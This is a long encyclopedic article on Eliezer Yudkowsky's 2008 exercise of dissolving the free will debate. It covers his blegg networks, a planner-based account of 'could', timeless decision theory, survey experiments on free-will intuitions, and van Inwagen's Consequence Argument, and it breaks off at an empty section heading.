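# Dissolving free will: Eliezer Yudkowsky's exercise for LessWrong readers

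## The exercise and the method behind it

Dissolving free will is a philosophy exercise that the American writer and AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky set for readers of his blog on March 8, 2008, in his post *Dissolving the Question*. He asked them to work out which steps in human thinking produce the argument over free will, without joining the argument. He called the task homework and counted it among the easier puzzles he had tried when he was first learning to reason well.

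Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. From 2006 he wrote for Overcoming Bias, a blog about errors of reasoning that he shared with the economist Robin Hanson. His linked posts, mostly from 2006 to 2009, are called the Sequences. They later moved to LessWrong, the discussion site he started in 2009, where readers still attempt the exercise. His own answer, published in June 2008, depends on how a mind makes plans.

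### The positions in the debate

Philosophers use "free will" to mean a significant kind of control over one's own actions, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Free Will* (2002). Many of them think nobody can deserve praise or blame without it. Determinism poses a problem for free will. On the working definition in the same encyclopedia's *Causal Determinism*, determinism is true if the way things are at one time, together with the laws of nature, fixes everything that happens afterward.

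People often confuse determinism with fatalism, the idea that certain events will happen no matter what anyone does. Under determinism, people's actions are among the causes of later events. Determinism also differs from predictability, since a chaotic system can obey exact laws even if no one inside the same world can predict what it will do.

Compatibilism is the view that free will can exist even if determinism is true, which incompatibilism denies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compatibilism* (2004) sets out two arguments for incompatibilism. The first is that a free agent must have been able to do otherwise, but determinism allows only one future for any given past. The second is that a free agent must be the ultimate source of her actions, but if determinism is true, conditions sufficient for all of them existed before she was born.

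Compatibilists usually reject some premise about what freedom requires. The seventeenth-century philosopher Thomas Hobbes, for instance, thought a man was free if he found "no stop" in doing what he had the will to do, and a man can be free in that sense even if determinism is true.

Incompatibilists who believe that people have free will are called libertarians, a label unrelated to the political one. They hold that earlier events do not determine every choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incompatibilist (Nondeterministic) Theories of Free Will* sorts them by what they think causes a free choice: some say nothing does, some say the agent's reasons do, without making the choice certain, and some say the agent herself does. Other incompatibilists conclude that nobody has free will.

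PhilPeople's *Free will* reports a 2020 survey with 1,758 respondents, in which 59 percent of philosophers accepted or leaned toward compatibilism, 19 percent toward libertarianism and 11 percent toward the view that there is no free will. Only 2.5 percent called the question too unclear to answer, and about 1 percent thought there was no fact of the matter.

### The assignment

Yudkowsky did not let readers answer the exercise by arguing that people have free will, that they lack it, or that it is or is not compatible with determinism, because he objected that philosophers, especially amateur and ancient ones, had this habit: "If you give them a question, they try to answer it." He also ruled out calling the question ill-posed, self-contradictory or untestable, as a skeptical blog reader would probably do. And he rejected evolutionary stories in which ancestors who believed in free will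 were more optimistic and left more children.

Yudkowsky wanted a "stack trace" of the algorithms in people's heads that produce the intuitions behind the debate. The term comes from programming. A program consists of functions that call other functions. When it crashes, the computer can print a list of the functions active at that moment, from the one that failed, through the one that called it, back to the start of the program. A programmer reads down the list to find where things went wrong.

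In the exercise, the debate corresponds to the crash. The reader starts with a thought such as "but could I really have chosen differently?" and works back to the mental operation that produced it, then to whatever triggered that operation. An algorithm here is a step-by-step description of how a mind turns information into a judgment or feeling.

The rules are odd because belief in free will is a fact about human psychology, and it remains one even if free will is refuted. Somebody could prove that free will is impossible and still have no idea what goes on in the mind of a person who thinks she has it. Yudkowsky took the approach from research on heuristics and biases, which studies people's systematic errors of judgment. Its key idea, as he put it, is that we can often learn more about how a mind works from its mistakes than from its correct answers.

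### The falling tree and the blegg

Yudkowsky had already worked through one case in *How An Algorithm Feels From Inside* (2008), the old question of whether a tree that falls in a forest makes a sound if nobody hears it. He remembered hearing people actually fight about this. One said that of course it does, like any other falling tree, and the other asked how there could be a sound that no one hears. The usual diagnosis is that the first person means vibrations in the air and the second means an experience of hearing, so they disagree only about what "sound" means. Yudkowsky thought this diagnosis was essentially correct, but he wanted to know why people have such arguments anyway.

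His explanation uses an imaginary factory where a worker sorts objects from a conveyor belt into two bins. "Bleggs" are blue, egg-shaped and furred, glow in the dark and contain vanadium. "Rubes" are red, cube-shaped and smooth, do not glow, and contain palladium. But about 2 percent of the blue eggs contain palladium.

Whether the worker should treat one of those as a blegg depends on what she needs to know. If she needs to know which bin to use, she should treat it as a rube. If she wants to know whether it will glow when the lights go off, she should treat it as a blegg, because these eggs glow as often as the rest. Once she has checked the color, shape, fur, glow and metal, she has no practical question left, yet "but is it *really* a blegg?" still seems unanswered.

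In *Neural Categories*, Yudkowsky sketched two simple networks that could do the sorting. Both have a unit for each of the five features, and links through which one unit's activity raises or lowers another's.

Network 1 links every feature directly to every other. With *n* features that takes *n*(*n* − 1)/2 links, so five features need ten. Network 2 links each feature only to a central unit that stands for the category, so five features need five links. With a hundred features, Network 1 needs 4,950 links and Network 2 needs 100.

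They also compute differently. In Network 1, activity passes back and forth among the features until it settles. Shown a furred, egg-shaped object of an unfamiliar reddish purple, it would end up predicting that the object glows and contains vanadium, even though it has no unit for "blegg". But settling can take a long time, or never happen, and the network can count the same evidence twice, because predicting a glow strengthens the prediction of vanadium, which then strengthens the prediction of a glow. Network 2 avoids these problems by passing activity once from the observed features to the center and out to the unobserved ones. However, it loses some detail. It can't easily store the fact that red objects never glow even when they otherwise resemble bleggs, as Network 1 can.

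Once all five features have known values, Network 1 has nothing left to compute, but the central unit in Network 2 can still vary, even though no sixth property of the object corresponds to it. This difference matters for the falling tree because Yudkowsky proposes that a mind built roughly like Network 2 would feel the unsettled unit as an unanswered question. People can't see their own neural structure by looking inward, so the question would seem to be about something they had failed to find out about the object, rather than about their own wiring. He gives Pluto as another example. We know its orbit, shape and mass, but people still argue over whether it is a planet.

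A statistical method known as naive Bayes, which Yudkowsky recommends understanding, has the same shape as Network 2 and makes the point more exactly. It treats the features *f* as independent of one another within a category *C*:

P(*C*, *f*₁, …, *f*₅) = P(*C*) × P(*f*₁ | *C*) × … × P(*f*₅ | *C*)

The category is useful because it helps one predict unobserved features from observed ones. After the fifth observation, the formula still gives a probability that the object is a blegg, but no features remain to be predicted.

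Yudkowsky says that neither network is biologically realistic. He offers only a "fair guess" that the brain is closer to the second, because natural selection favors designs that are fast and use few resources. He ran no experiment. The networks show that a fairly simple system *could* produce a leftover question of this kind, but not that human arguments about trees arise this way. One reader commented under *How An Algorithm Feels From Inside* that people had used sayings such as "a rose by any other name" to warn against confusing labels with things long before anyone knew about neurons. That seems right, and the networks add a possible mechanism for the confusion.

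The homework requires a mechanism, though, and the tree example shows why other kinds of answer fall short. Proving that the two disputants expect exactly the same experiences shows only *that* they are confused. Someone might add that people who called arguments meaningless used to lose social status, so humans acquired an instinct to argue over words. This is a guess about *why* the confusion exists, and even if true, it would not explain how the confusion works. The network shows *how* the confusion arises by breaking it into parts that are not confusing.

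Yudkowsky called the evolutionary story about free will "completely bogus," which is harsher than his argument needs, because such a story could be true and still answer a different question. Talking about the brain doesn't help by itself either. Yudkowsky and Nesov warn in *How An Algorithm Feels*, a wiki entry on the method, that "An algorithm does it!" might as well be an appeal to magic without a detailed walkthrough.

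### Changing the question

Later on the day he gave the assignment, Yudkowsky suggested a way to recognize questions that need this treatment in *Wrong Questions*. He advised being suspicious of a question if you cannot imagine any concrete state of the world that would answer it. Nobody will ever learn what Queen Elizabeth I thought as she woke on her fortieth birthday, but anyone can imagine possible answers, so that question is sound. For free will, he asked what state of affairs could count as having it, whether physics is deterministic or includes randomness.

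This works less smoothly than Yudkowsky implied, because both of the larger camps can imagine an answer to the question about free will. A compatibilist can describe a woman who does what she wants with nothing in her way. A libertarian can describe one whose reasons favor an option but who still has a real chance, until she decides, of taking another. Critics of the libertarian picture reply that only luck would then separate the two outcomes, an objection the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses at length. Many people feel that each of these answers misses the point, but that is a weaker sign of a defective question than the one he described.

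*Righting a Wrong Question*, published the next day, gives his remedy, which is to replace "Why do I have free will?" with "Why do I think I have free will?" The first question may have no answer, since there may be nothing to explain, but the second must have one because the belief is a real event in a brain, with causes that someone could trace.

Yudkowsky demonstrated the method on his belief that he is wearing socks. He believes this because he sees them, and he sees them because his retina is sending signals to his visual cortex. The retina sends those signals because light is bouncing off the socks, and the light bounces off them because they are on his feet. The chain ends at the socks, so the fact explains the belief. A traveler who mistakes a mirage for a lake also has a belief with a causal history, but that history contains no lake, so it explains the belief *away*. The procedure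 is the same in both cases, and a person can follow it without knowing beforehand which kind of case it is.

That makes the second question more neutral than the assignment, where Yudkowsky used words like "illusion" and "mistake." If people detect free will in themselves the way they detect socks, the trace should lead to free will.

Yudkowsky required that every link in the chain be something one can break down into parts that are not themselves confusing, as one can with retinas and light. This rules out the tempting answer "I believe I have free will because I have it." Anyone who claims to perceive free will must explain what the sensor is and how it interacts with the thing it senses.

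A reader objected that the sock example fails this standard because it skips the step in which the brain recognizes socks in a pattern of light, whatever their angle, color, or number of holes. Nobody could explain that step well at the time. The objection is valid, but it only partly weakens the example, because people did at least know what kind of process they were looking for.

I would be more worried, if I held the view, about beliefs that do not come through the senses.

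The belief that seven is prime is true, even though nobody gets it from contact with the number seven. If "free will" names a pattern in how people reach decisions, as many compatibilists think, the sensor for free will may be a person's ordinary awareness of her own deliberation.

### Knowing when to stop

Yudkowsky credits at least a fifth of a skilled reasoner's practical success to not stopping too early, so a reader needs a way to tell when she has finished. His first test is how she feels. A reader who still has a faint sense of an open question, or suspects that a fast talker has fooled her, has not dissolved anything yet. "When you're really done, you'll know you're done," he writes, and he compares it to waking from a dream.

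He then concedes that although finishing brings the feeling of having finished, people can also have that feeling when they have only won an argument. A lingering doubt therefore shows that work remains, but having no doubt doesn't show that the work is finished. For example, a reader who commented on Yudkowsky's posts said he had always found the debate over Pluto borderline nonsensical, much as a Network 1 mind would. He had no leftover question, and he had not needed to explain anything to get rid of one.

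Even the half of the test that Yudkowsky keeps is open to doubt. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends, and they still look unequal to people who have measured them. Similarly, if a central unit in the brain produces the sense of a leftover question, learning about the unit will not necessarily remove that sense. It can change whether a person treats the sense as information about trees or planets. A reader might therefore understand the matter completely and still feel that a question remains. Relying on a feeling is also in some tension with Yudkowsky's firm insistence that introspection does not reveal the brain's machinery.

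His other criterion holds up better. He says a reader has finished when she can describe the algorithm in enough detail to walk through the thought process and show where each intuition comes from. Other people can check a written account of this kind for steps that assume what they should explain, and can check whether it predicts when the puzzlement will appear. The blegg model predicts that people will argue about cases where only some of the features that usually occur together are present, and hardly ever about a tree that falls in front of a crowd.

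A trace for free will has more to explain. It has to show how the mind produces the sense that several actions are open to a person, and also the sense that physics rules out all but one of them. It must also explain why most of the philosophers in the 2020 survey see no conflict between free will and determinism, while many other people feel one immediately.

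## Why several actions feel possible

In *Possibility and Could-ness*, Yudkowsky (2008) traced the sense of having options to the way a mind makes plans. He began by asking readers to explain the word "could", as when someone thinks she could have left a toddler in a burning orphanage, without using synonyms such as "can" or "possible". When three apples are on a table, it is easy to say what the world is like, but harder to say what arrangement of matter makes it true that there could be four.

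One commenter suggested that if there couldn't be four apples on a table, the table might have a pressure-sensitive detonator attached. The detonator would be a real difference between that table and an ordinary one, but it matters to whether there could be four apples only because we imagine somebody adding an apple and work out what would happen next. Yudkowsky thought possibility belonged to this imagining, and he looked for a mental process that does it.

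### Searching forward from the start

His model is a planner, one of the earliest and simplest kinds of AI program. A programmer gives it a starting state, a goal and a set of actions, each of which turns one state into another. The program searches for a series of actions that leads from the starting state to the goal.

In forward search, the planner keeps a growing collection of states that it knows how to reach. At first the collection holds only the start. The planner works out what each action would do there and adds the results, then does the same from each new state. If *R*ₖ is the set of states it can reach in at most *k* steps, and *f*(*s*, *a*) is the state that action *a* produces from state *s*, then

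*R*ₖ₊₁ = *R*ₖ ∪ { *f*(*s*, *a*) : *s* in *R*ₖ, *a* any available action }

Once the goal is in the collection, the planner has a plan. A driver who knows the way from San Jose to San Francisco, and from there to Berkeley, knows a way from San Jose to Berkeley.

The planner uses its actions to work out which states it can reach, so it can't work out which actions are reachable in the same way. For example, a person can break a window because she can throw a rock and the rock would break it. If the planner did not already treat throwing as something it can do, its collection of reachable states would never grow beyond the starting state. It therefore has to label its basic actions "reachable" before the search begins, without checking which of them it will perform, because the search decides that.

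Yudkowsky proposes that human brains run an instinctive planner of this sort, and that people experience its "reachable" label as "I can do it". They mistake part of their own machinery for a fact about the world, as with the central unit in the blegg network. The planner also needs a label for things it has ruled out, such as perpetual motion machines, so that it doesn't waste time looking for ways to build them. When people hear that the world is deterministic, he says, they translate this as "all actions except one are impossible". They then feel a contradiction because this puts the "ruled out" label on actions already labeled "reachable".

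The computer scientist Scott Aaronson pointed out in the comments that people never consider most of the things they could do, such as jumping off a cliff in a clown suit. He suggested talking about the mind's space of possible states instead of its algorithms. This is a fairly small change, because the planner labels its actions before it searches. But it means that something can feel possible to a person even if she has never evaluated it.

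### "Could, if I wanted"

For example, a deterministic planner in front of the orphanage might have two available actions, "run in" and "stay out". If it scores "run in" at 7 (10 for saving the child minus 3 for burns) and "stay out" at 0, it would output "run in", and would do so every time it started with these numbers.

The planner still has to evaluate both actions, because it chooses to run in only after comparing that action's score of 7 with the 0 for staying out. A programmer could replace the planner with one line of code that always prints "run in", but someone would have to make the comparison first. The replacement would also keep printing "run in" if the fire got worse. If burns subtracted 12 points, running in would score −2, and the planner would stay out.

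This gives a plain meaning to "it could have stayed out, if it had wanted to". The planner's wants are its scores, and with different scores the same procedure would have produced the other action. But with burns at 3, it was never going to stay out. Yudkowsky accepts both kinds of statement about a man on a cliff who has no wish to die. The man could jump if he wanted to, and it is physically impossible that he will, because he won't want to. Yudkowsky told a commenter, "Choosing does not require that it be physically possible to have chosen differently."

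People also use "could" to mean that something has some probability. "I could have a heart attack at any time" uses this meaning, unlike "I could have a heart attack any time I wanted to". An engineer who knows the orphanage planner's scores will give "stay out" a probability of zero, even though it is still on the planner's list of actions. People easily confuse the two meanings because, while deliberating, they don't know what they will choose and so give some probability to every option they are seriously considering.

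Another commenter thought this was empty, because one might as well say that Mars could be anywhere in its orbit, meaning only that it would be somewhere else if it were different. Unlike Mars, though, the planner reaches its output by working through the alternatives, so the "if" describes a step in how the decision happens. This doesn't settle whether it is the "could" that people care about.

### People who cannot want the alternative

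A reader who had taken a course on free will told Yudkowsky that his position was almost exactly classical compatibilism. Philosophers in that tradition, including G. E. Moore in 1912, had suggested a conditional analysis of "could", in which "she could have done otherwise" means roughly that she would have done otherwise if she had chosen to.

Chisholm (1964), in *Human Freedom and the Self*, objected that the conditional can be true of someone who could not have acted differently. Suppose a murderer would have held his fire if he had chosen to, but could not have chosen to. Then the conditional doesn't show that he could have held his fire. Keith Lehrer gave a similar case in 1968, about a person with a pathological aversion to red candies. She would succeed if she tried to take one, but she can't bring herself to try.

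Compatibilists have kept working on the analysis. Sekatskaya and Schurz (2021) defend a version based on abilities that an agent would exercise successfully if she tried under the right conditions. Others treat an ability as a disposition, like the fragility of a glass that nobody has dropped. In *Dispositional accounts of abilities*, Vetter and Jaster (2017) find that this approach has some of the same problems as the older one.

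The objection is weaker against an explanation of why people believe they have several options, which is what Yudkowsky set out to give. A planner can label an action "reachable" even if, for whatever reason, it will never select that action. If the woman in Lehrer's example feels that the candies are within her reach, the label explains why, even if the feeling misleads her about her abilities.

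But she might equally feel that she *can't* take one. Reaching into a bowl is as basic an action as throwing a rock, so the planner should label it reachable, yet many people with phobias would say "I can't" and mean it. Yudkowsky's account needs a further rule for when fear, habit or repeated failure removes the label, and he does not give one.

Yudkowsky also goes beyond explaining the feeling that several actions are possible. He tells readers that "I could have chosen differently" is *true* in his sense. That is a claim about what the sentence means, and Chisholm's objection fully applies to it. A later commenter replied that whether choice requires real alternatives is "a matter of definitions, not fact."

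### Supposing an output that never comes

Given its program and its scores, the orphanage planner must output "run in", just as 7 × 8 must equal 56. Supposing that it outputs "stay out" therefore contradicts a mathematical fact, and in standard logic anything follows from a contradiction. If the planner could prove from its own code that it will run in, it could also prove both "if I stay out, the child lives" and "if I stay out, the child dies", and neither proof would help it decide.

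In *Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky (2010) accepts that every decision an agent imagines, except the one she will make, belongs to a logically inconsistent world. He replies that she doesn't yet know which worlds are inconsistent. Even if she can guess her decision, she doesn't know it for certain while more thinking might change her mind.

Under timeless decision theory, an agent should choose as though she were determining the result of the computation she is carrying out, wherever else that computation may occur. The theory's best-known test is Newcomb's problem. A being that has always predicted people correctly offers her a transparent box containing $1,000 and a closed box. It has already put $1 million in the closed box if it predicted that she would take only that one, or nothing if it predicted that she would take both. The being leaves before she chooses.

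If she follows causal decision theory, she considers only what her action physically causes. She takes both boxes, because nothing she does now can change what is in them. If she follows timeless decision theory, she treats the prediction as a second run of her own reasoning, or of something that matches it. When she imagines taking one box, she must also imagine that the being predicted this, so she takes one box and gets the million.

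The theories disagree about what would have happened if she had chosen differently. Yudkowsky concedes that nobody can observe this, because we can test only the prediction about the action she actually takes. He defends his way of imagining the alternatives partly by arguing that an agent who tried the other option once, out of curiosity, would get the result his theory predicts.

In 2009, Yudkowsky claimed that an explicit timeless decision theory, together with his earlier posts, would remove the last trace of the free will question. His 2010 paper does not accomplish this. He postpones the formal version of the algorithm, and his examples start with a diagram that already shows which events depend on the agent's computation. He does not explain how the agent should work out those dependencies in an unfamiliar case.

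The feeling of having options may not require this theory. The orphanage planner doesn't reason about its own code. It plugs in "stay out" as a possible action and calculates what the fire would do.

*The Experience of Free Agency* (Deery and Nahmias, 2023) describes a philosophical theory of human planning very close to Yudkowsky's account, though it does not cite him. In this theory, which Deery developed, a person who is deliberating treats her choice as a variable that can take several values, and ignores its causes so that she can compare the effects of each value. When she thinks about determinism, she places the same choice in a larger model where earlier events allow it only one value. The two models feel inconsistent when she holds both in mind. The philosopher Jenann Ismael compares them to close and distant views of the same building, which don't contradict each other.

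Deery and Nahmias add a reason why the options feel so open. When a plate falls without breaking, "it could have broken" may mean only that nobody knew it wouldn't. Someone who is deliberating also sets aside things she does know, such as the fact that her choice will have causes, so her options seem more open than ignorance alone would make them.

### What people report about choosing

If "reachable" is a label on an action with no condition attached, people should feel that they can do either thing, and the condition "if I wanted" should appear only when someone analyzes the feeling. John Stuart Mill said the opposite in 1865, that people who think they could have acted differently always imagine having known or wanted something different.

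A 2004 survey by Eddy Nahmias and colleagues supported Mill's view. They asked participants to think of a tough decision and say what they meant by "I could have chosen otherwise". Most chose "only if something had been different" over "even if everything at the moment of choice had been exactly the same".

Deery, Bedke and Nichols (2013), in *Phenomenal Abilities*, doubted that the survey had captured the experience, partly because it asked about past decisions and partly because those decisions were hard. When Martin Luther supposedly said "I can do no other", he was expressing commitment, and he may still have felt that the decision was up to him. The researchers ran three online studies with simpler choices. Participants first rated whether it felt as if they could take either option. Those who agreed then read about determinism under the neutral name "causal completeness", with a volcanic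 eruption and Barack Obama's choice of Joe Biden as examples, and answered comprehension questions. Finally, they rated from 1 to 7 whether determinism would make their experience or their earlier statement wrong.

| Situation | Participants | Mean rating of conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined sled ride, with a fork ahead | 27 | 4.93 |
| Imagined sled ride, many years ago | 45 | 5.24 |
| Imagined donation to one of two tree charities | 35 | 5.60 |
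| Real donation to one of two tree charities | 37 | 5.78 |
| Real donation to a tree charity or a children's cancer charity | 40 | 5.85 |
| Real choice between two buttons, one with a 5-cent bonus | 41 | 5.34 |
| Same buttons, not knowing which has the bonus | 38 | 2.66 |

In the five conditions where people were asked how it felt to have a choice, 195 of 214 agreed that they seemed able to take either option. This result and the ratings above the midpoint of 4 both fit Yudkowsky's account.

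However, the wording may have raised the ratings. Participants were told in training that under determinism a decision "had to happen", and in most conditions they were then asked whether they "couldn't really have chosen differently", which is nearly the same thing. In the sled studies, they were instead asked whether something was "mistaken" about the feeling or the statement, and the average ratings were the lowest of the six, though still above the midpoint.

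The last row is also weaker evidence than it looks. Deery and colleagues take it to show that the sense of having options is more than ignorance of the future. But they asked about not knowing which button had the bonus, and the relevant ignorance is about which button one will *choose*.

Having an experience is also different from judging what it implies. The philosopher Terry Horgan argues that people can tell by introspection that their experience doesn't present their actions as determined, but can't tell that it presents them as *undetermined*. Yudkowsky needs only the first, weaker claim, because his planner doesn't represent the causes of its own choice.

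In studies from 2005 and 2006, Nahmias and colleagues asked people about free will directly. They described a supercomputer that predicts, twenty years before a man named Jeremy is born, that he will rob a bank. Seventy-six percent of participants said Jeremy robbed the bank of his own free will, which suggested that most people are compatibilists by instinct.

Nadelhoffer, Rose and colleagues (2020), in *Natural Compatibilism, Indeterminism, and Intrusive Metaphysics*, suspected that participants had not really accepted the determinism in the story. They gave each of 1,296 people in the United States one of twelve versions, which featured either the supercomputer or a universe that replays identically forever, and either a human or a robot. They asked how likely the character was to do something other than what the story had fixed. Half the people who read about a specific act gave an answer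 above zero, as did about two thirds of those who read a story without one. People who answered above zero were much more likely to say that the character had free will. Among those who read about a specific act, 52 percent of them said so, compared with 27 percent of those who answered zero. For the other stories, the figures were 45 and 13 percent. Among those who answered zero and had read about a human, only 39 percent said he was free.

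This looks like the confusion Yudkowsky warned about, in which people go from "he could, if he wanted" to "there is some chance that he will". Nadelhoffer and colleagues consider the reply that participants meant only that Jeremy would have acted differently if something earlier had been different. They answer that the same would be true of the robots, and participants gave the robots lower chances. But the bottom of the scale was labelled "very unlikely", not "impossible", so a participant who moved the slider slightly above zero may not have been rejecting determinism.

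Yudkowsky's account has more trouble explaining evidence that people's judgments about free will depend on the *kind* of determinism. Cova's *A Defense of Natural Compatibilism* describes an experiment in which Nahmias told people about a planet where every decision the inhabitants make is completely caused. 72 percent said the inhabitants could act of their own free will when the causes were thoughts, desires and plans, but 18 percent said so when the causes were brain processes. Only one action is possible in either case, so a clash between "reachable" and "impossible" should arise equally in both.

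Cova's preferred explanation is that many people take the brain story to mean that a person's thoughts and desires have no effect on what she does. A brain story can avoid giving this impression. In *A Naturalistic Vision of Free Will*, Nahmias and Thompson told 122 students about Jill, whose brain scanner lets scientists predict her every decision perfectly. The story also described her considering how to vote, and 91 percent said she voted for governor of her own free will.

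This can't explain all the conflict people report, because Deery and colleagues still found conflict after training their participants not to confuse determinism with fatalism. But some people seem to object to determinism mainly because they think it would mean their deliberation has no effect on what they do.

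## Control, determinism and being the source of a choice

People who expect determinism to make their deliberation useless must have some picture of how choices and laws of nature fit together, even if they have never put it into words. Yudkowsky was blaming such pictures for the free will debate by January 1997, when he wrote in a mailing list post, *Free will: The Answer*, that everything people say about free will comes from how they view causality. His reason was that people talked about free will long before they knew any physics. In June 2008 he described three faulty pictures and corrected each.

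### Three pictures of cause and effect

Yudkowsky uses diagrams with arrows from causes to effects. In *Thou Art Physics* (2008), the faulty diagram shows "Me" and "Physics" as separate causes, each with an arrow to "Future". If physics alone fixes the future, "Me" has no effect on it. He thinks people assume this picture implicitly rather than believe it explicitly, and that it makes some arguments sound reasonable, such as the claim in press releases about brain scans that "it's not you who chooses, it's your brain".

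Yudkowsky's correction is to put "me" inside "physics". Nobody seriously asks whether a hand or its fingers, thumb and palm picked up a cup, because anyone can see that those parts make up the hand. But nobody can picture how atoms make up a woman who is afraid of fire, so people treat the woman and her atoms as competing causes.

One reader objected that if a full description of the particles is enough to explain the next state of the world, adding that a human controls it is redundant. Another answered that the description already includes the human, and that a different human would lead to a different future. That seems right, and it means physics and human control are not competing explanations. However, a rock is part of physics too, so control must require more than being part of physics.

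*Timeless Control* (2008) uses a light bulb to illustrate a faulty picture of determinism. At 7:00 a.m. someone is deciding whether to turn the bulb on. People may imagine that at 6:00, the dawn of time in this example, a "Determinator" wrote down what she would choose at 7:00 and, *separately*, whether the bulb would be on at 7:02. Causal arrows then run from the Determinator to the choice and to the bulb, but none runs from the choice to the bulb. If that were right, flipping the switch would make no difference, which is fatalism.

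In the corrected diagram, one arrow runs from 6:00 to 7:00 and another from 7:00 to 7:02. Yudkowsky prefers it for two reasons. First, physical causes act on their immediate surroundings, so nothing at 6:00 can affect the bulb at 7:02 except through what happens in between. Second, nobody could calculate the state of the bulb from the state of the world at 6:00 without also calculating something exactly like the person making up her mind at 7:00.

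He also thinks people expect too much of control. A lamp can change between 7:00 and 7:02, but nobody has ever seen the lamp *at 7:02* go from off to on. For a moment itself to change, it would need a second kind of time to change in, and moments of that second time would need a third. Controlling the lamp must therefore mean determining its state at 7:02, without changing that moment.

*The Ultimate Source* (2008) argues that a decision can have more than one true cause. Suppose a woman runs into a burning orphanage, and would not have done so if her parents hadn't taught her to help people. It can seem that her parents made the decision. Yudkowsky replies that events have long causal histories with many branches. For example, an asteroid landing on Lee Harvey Oswald could have prevented the assassination of John F. Kennedy. The woman's upbringing and her decision can both be causes of the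 rescue, but only she considered what to do about this particular fire.

### Screening off

Her parents affect the rescue only through the brain they helped to shape. In the language of causal modeling, her present state screens off the past:

P(future | present, past) = P(future | present)

The bar means "given". Once someone knows the complete present state, learning about the past doesn't improve her prediction. If two women had different childhoods but now had exactly the same brain and faced the same fire, they would be equally likely to run in.

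Kip Werking, a reader who had drafted a paper on biases that favor belief in free will, objected that the present does not screen off the past. In billiards, ball A hits ball B, which hits C, which hits D, and anyone can trace D's motion back to A. This is true, but the formula allows for it. Although A is a cause of D's motion, someone who knows exactly how C is moving can predict D's motion without knowing about A.

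The formula is also neutral about determinism. It holds for a random walk, where each step is a coin toss from wherever the last one ended. And if determinism is true, a complete description of the past makes the present redundant too:

P(future | present, past) = P(future | past)

Anyone who knew everything about 6:00, along with the laws, could already work out 7:00, so the probabilities alone give the present no special role. Yudkowsky gets that role from the causal arrows. The bulb changes if he imagines changing the choice at 7:00 and leaving 6:00 alone, but not if he imagines changing 6:00 and holding 7:00 in place. This is a good reason to say that the choice makes a difference, but it doesn't show that the person could have chosen differently.

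### The Consequence Argument

The philosopher Peter van Inwagen denies that she could have, if determinism is true. Mickelson, Campbell and White (2023), in *Introduction, Wiley Companion to Free Will*, call his Consequence Argument the most influential argument for the traditional kind of incompatibilism. He argues that if determinism is true, everything people do follows from the laws of nature and the state of the world before people existed. Nobody controls either of those, so nobody controls what follows from them.

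A course handout by the philosopher Ted Sider, *Van Inwagen's Consequence Argument*, makes this more exact. A true proposition is *unalterable* if nothing anyone has ever been able to do might have had the consequence that it was false. The first rule is that every necessary truth is unalterable. The second is that if *p* and "if *p* then *q*" are both unalterable, so is *q*. Let *L* describe all the laws of nature, let *P*₀ describe the world in the time of the dinosaurs, and let *F* be "she ran into the orphanage".

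1. If determinism is true, then it is a necessary truth that if *L*, then if *P*₀, then *F*.
2. By the rule about necessary truths, this whole conditional is unalterable.
3. *L* is unalterable, so "if *P*₀ then *F*" is unalterable.
4. *P*₀ is unalterable, so *F* is unalterable.

These steps use none of Yudkowsky's three faulty pictures. Van Inwagen can agree that the woman is part of physics, that the rescue has many causes, and that the age of the dinosaurs affects it only through her. Screening off does not answer the argument, because if we insert the state of her brain between *P*₀ and *F*, the same steps make that state unalterable too.

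In *Timeless Control*, Yudkowsky gives another reply, using the example of someone who freely rescues three toddlers at 6:30. By 7:30 nobody can change what she did, but people still give her credit for it. He asks why a fixed future should take away her freedom if a fixed past doesn't. An incompatibilist can answer that by 7:30 the rescue is fixed because she carried it out, whereas under determinism there were sufficient conditions for it before she was born.

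A better reply depends on what "able" means. In Yudkowsky's sense, the woman was able to stay out, because she would have stayed out if she had wanted to. If she had stayed out, either the past or the laws would have been different. The philosopher David Lewis argued in 1981 that this doesn't give her an incredible power, because she doesn't need to be able to break a law of nature, only to do something that she would have done only if the laws had been slightly different. When Yudkowsky imagines changing the choice at 7:00 while keeping everything at 6:00 the same, he is also supposing a small break in the laws. But he doesn't use this to answer van Inwagen, and Chisholm's objection about people who cannot want the alternative would apply again to such an answer.

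Whether or not the argument succeeds, a complete trace of the debate should explain why the argument's second rule feels so obvious. Yudkowsky's planner suggests one explanation. A driver who can't reopen a closed bridge, and knows it is the only way to an island, rules out going to the island. If she reasons the same way about the distant past and her own actions, she will rule out every action except one. But Yudkowsky does not trace this step himself.

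### Requiredism

In *Thou Art Physics*, Yudkowsky says his position might be called "requiredism", because he thinks choice, control and moral responsibility require determinism, at least in patches.

1. To control the future is to bring some part of it about in accordance with one's desires and plans.
2. This takes order. Amid "utter chaos", one thought could not judge another, and nobody could get from uncertainty to a decision.
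3. Whatever a mind is made of has to supply this order. If minds weren't made of brains, they would be made of something else, with laws of its own.
4. So if a person determines the future, the laws of whatever she is made of determine it too.

Determinism doesn't follow from order, because order comes in degrees. A doctor can control an infection with a drug that works 95 percent of the time, and a woman whose reasons give her a 99 percent chance of running into the orphanage isn't living in chaos. Yudkowsky concludes that control requires determinism, but his premises show only that it requires a fair amount of reliability.

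A reader pointed out that requiredism was an old idea. David Hume had argued for it in the eighteenth century, and van Inwagen calls this line of thought the *Mind* argument, after the journal that published several versions. Another reader complained that Yudkowsky had not dealt with libertarians who want free will to fit into the natural world.

Robert Kane, a leading libertarian about free will, argues in *Libertarianism* (2009) that free will requires "ultimate responsibility", the power to originate at least some of one's own purposes. He holds that people use this power in "self-forming actions", when they are torn between two options and have reasons they endorse for each. According to the website Information Philosopher, Kane's theory treats reasons and motives as contributing causes of such a choice, with some indeterminism at the moment of choosing.

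Requiredism doesn't refute this, because Kane's world has plenty of order, and the woman acts for her own reasons whichever way she goes. A more serious problem is that the chance doesn't seem to give her any extra control. If two women were exactly alike until the moment of choice, and one ran in while the other walked away, nothing either had thought or wanted beforehand would explain the difference. Kane denies that this makes the choice mere luck, because each woman does something she was trying to do. That is a fair defense of each action by itself, but it doesn't explain why one happened instead of the other. Yudkowsky's suspicion of indeterminism looks justified on this point.

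Van Inwagen noticed that his own argument and the *Mind* argument have similar structures, which suggests that if one is sound, so is the other. If both are sound, nobody can act freely, whether determinism is true or false. Mickelson and colleagues report that he concluded that free will exists but is a mystery.

### The extra chooser

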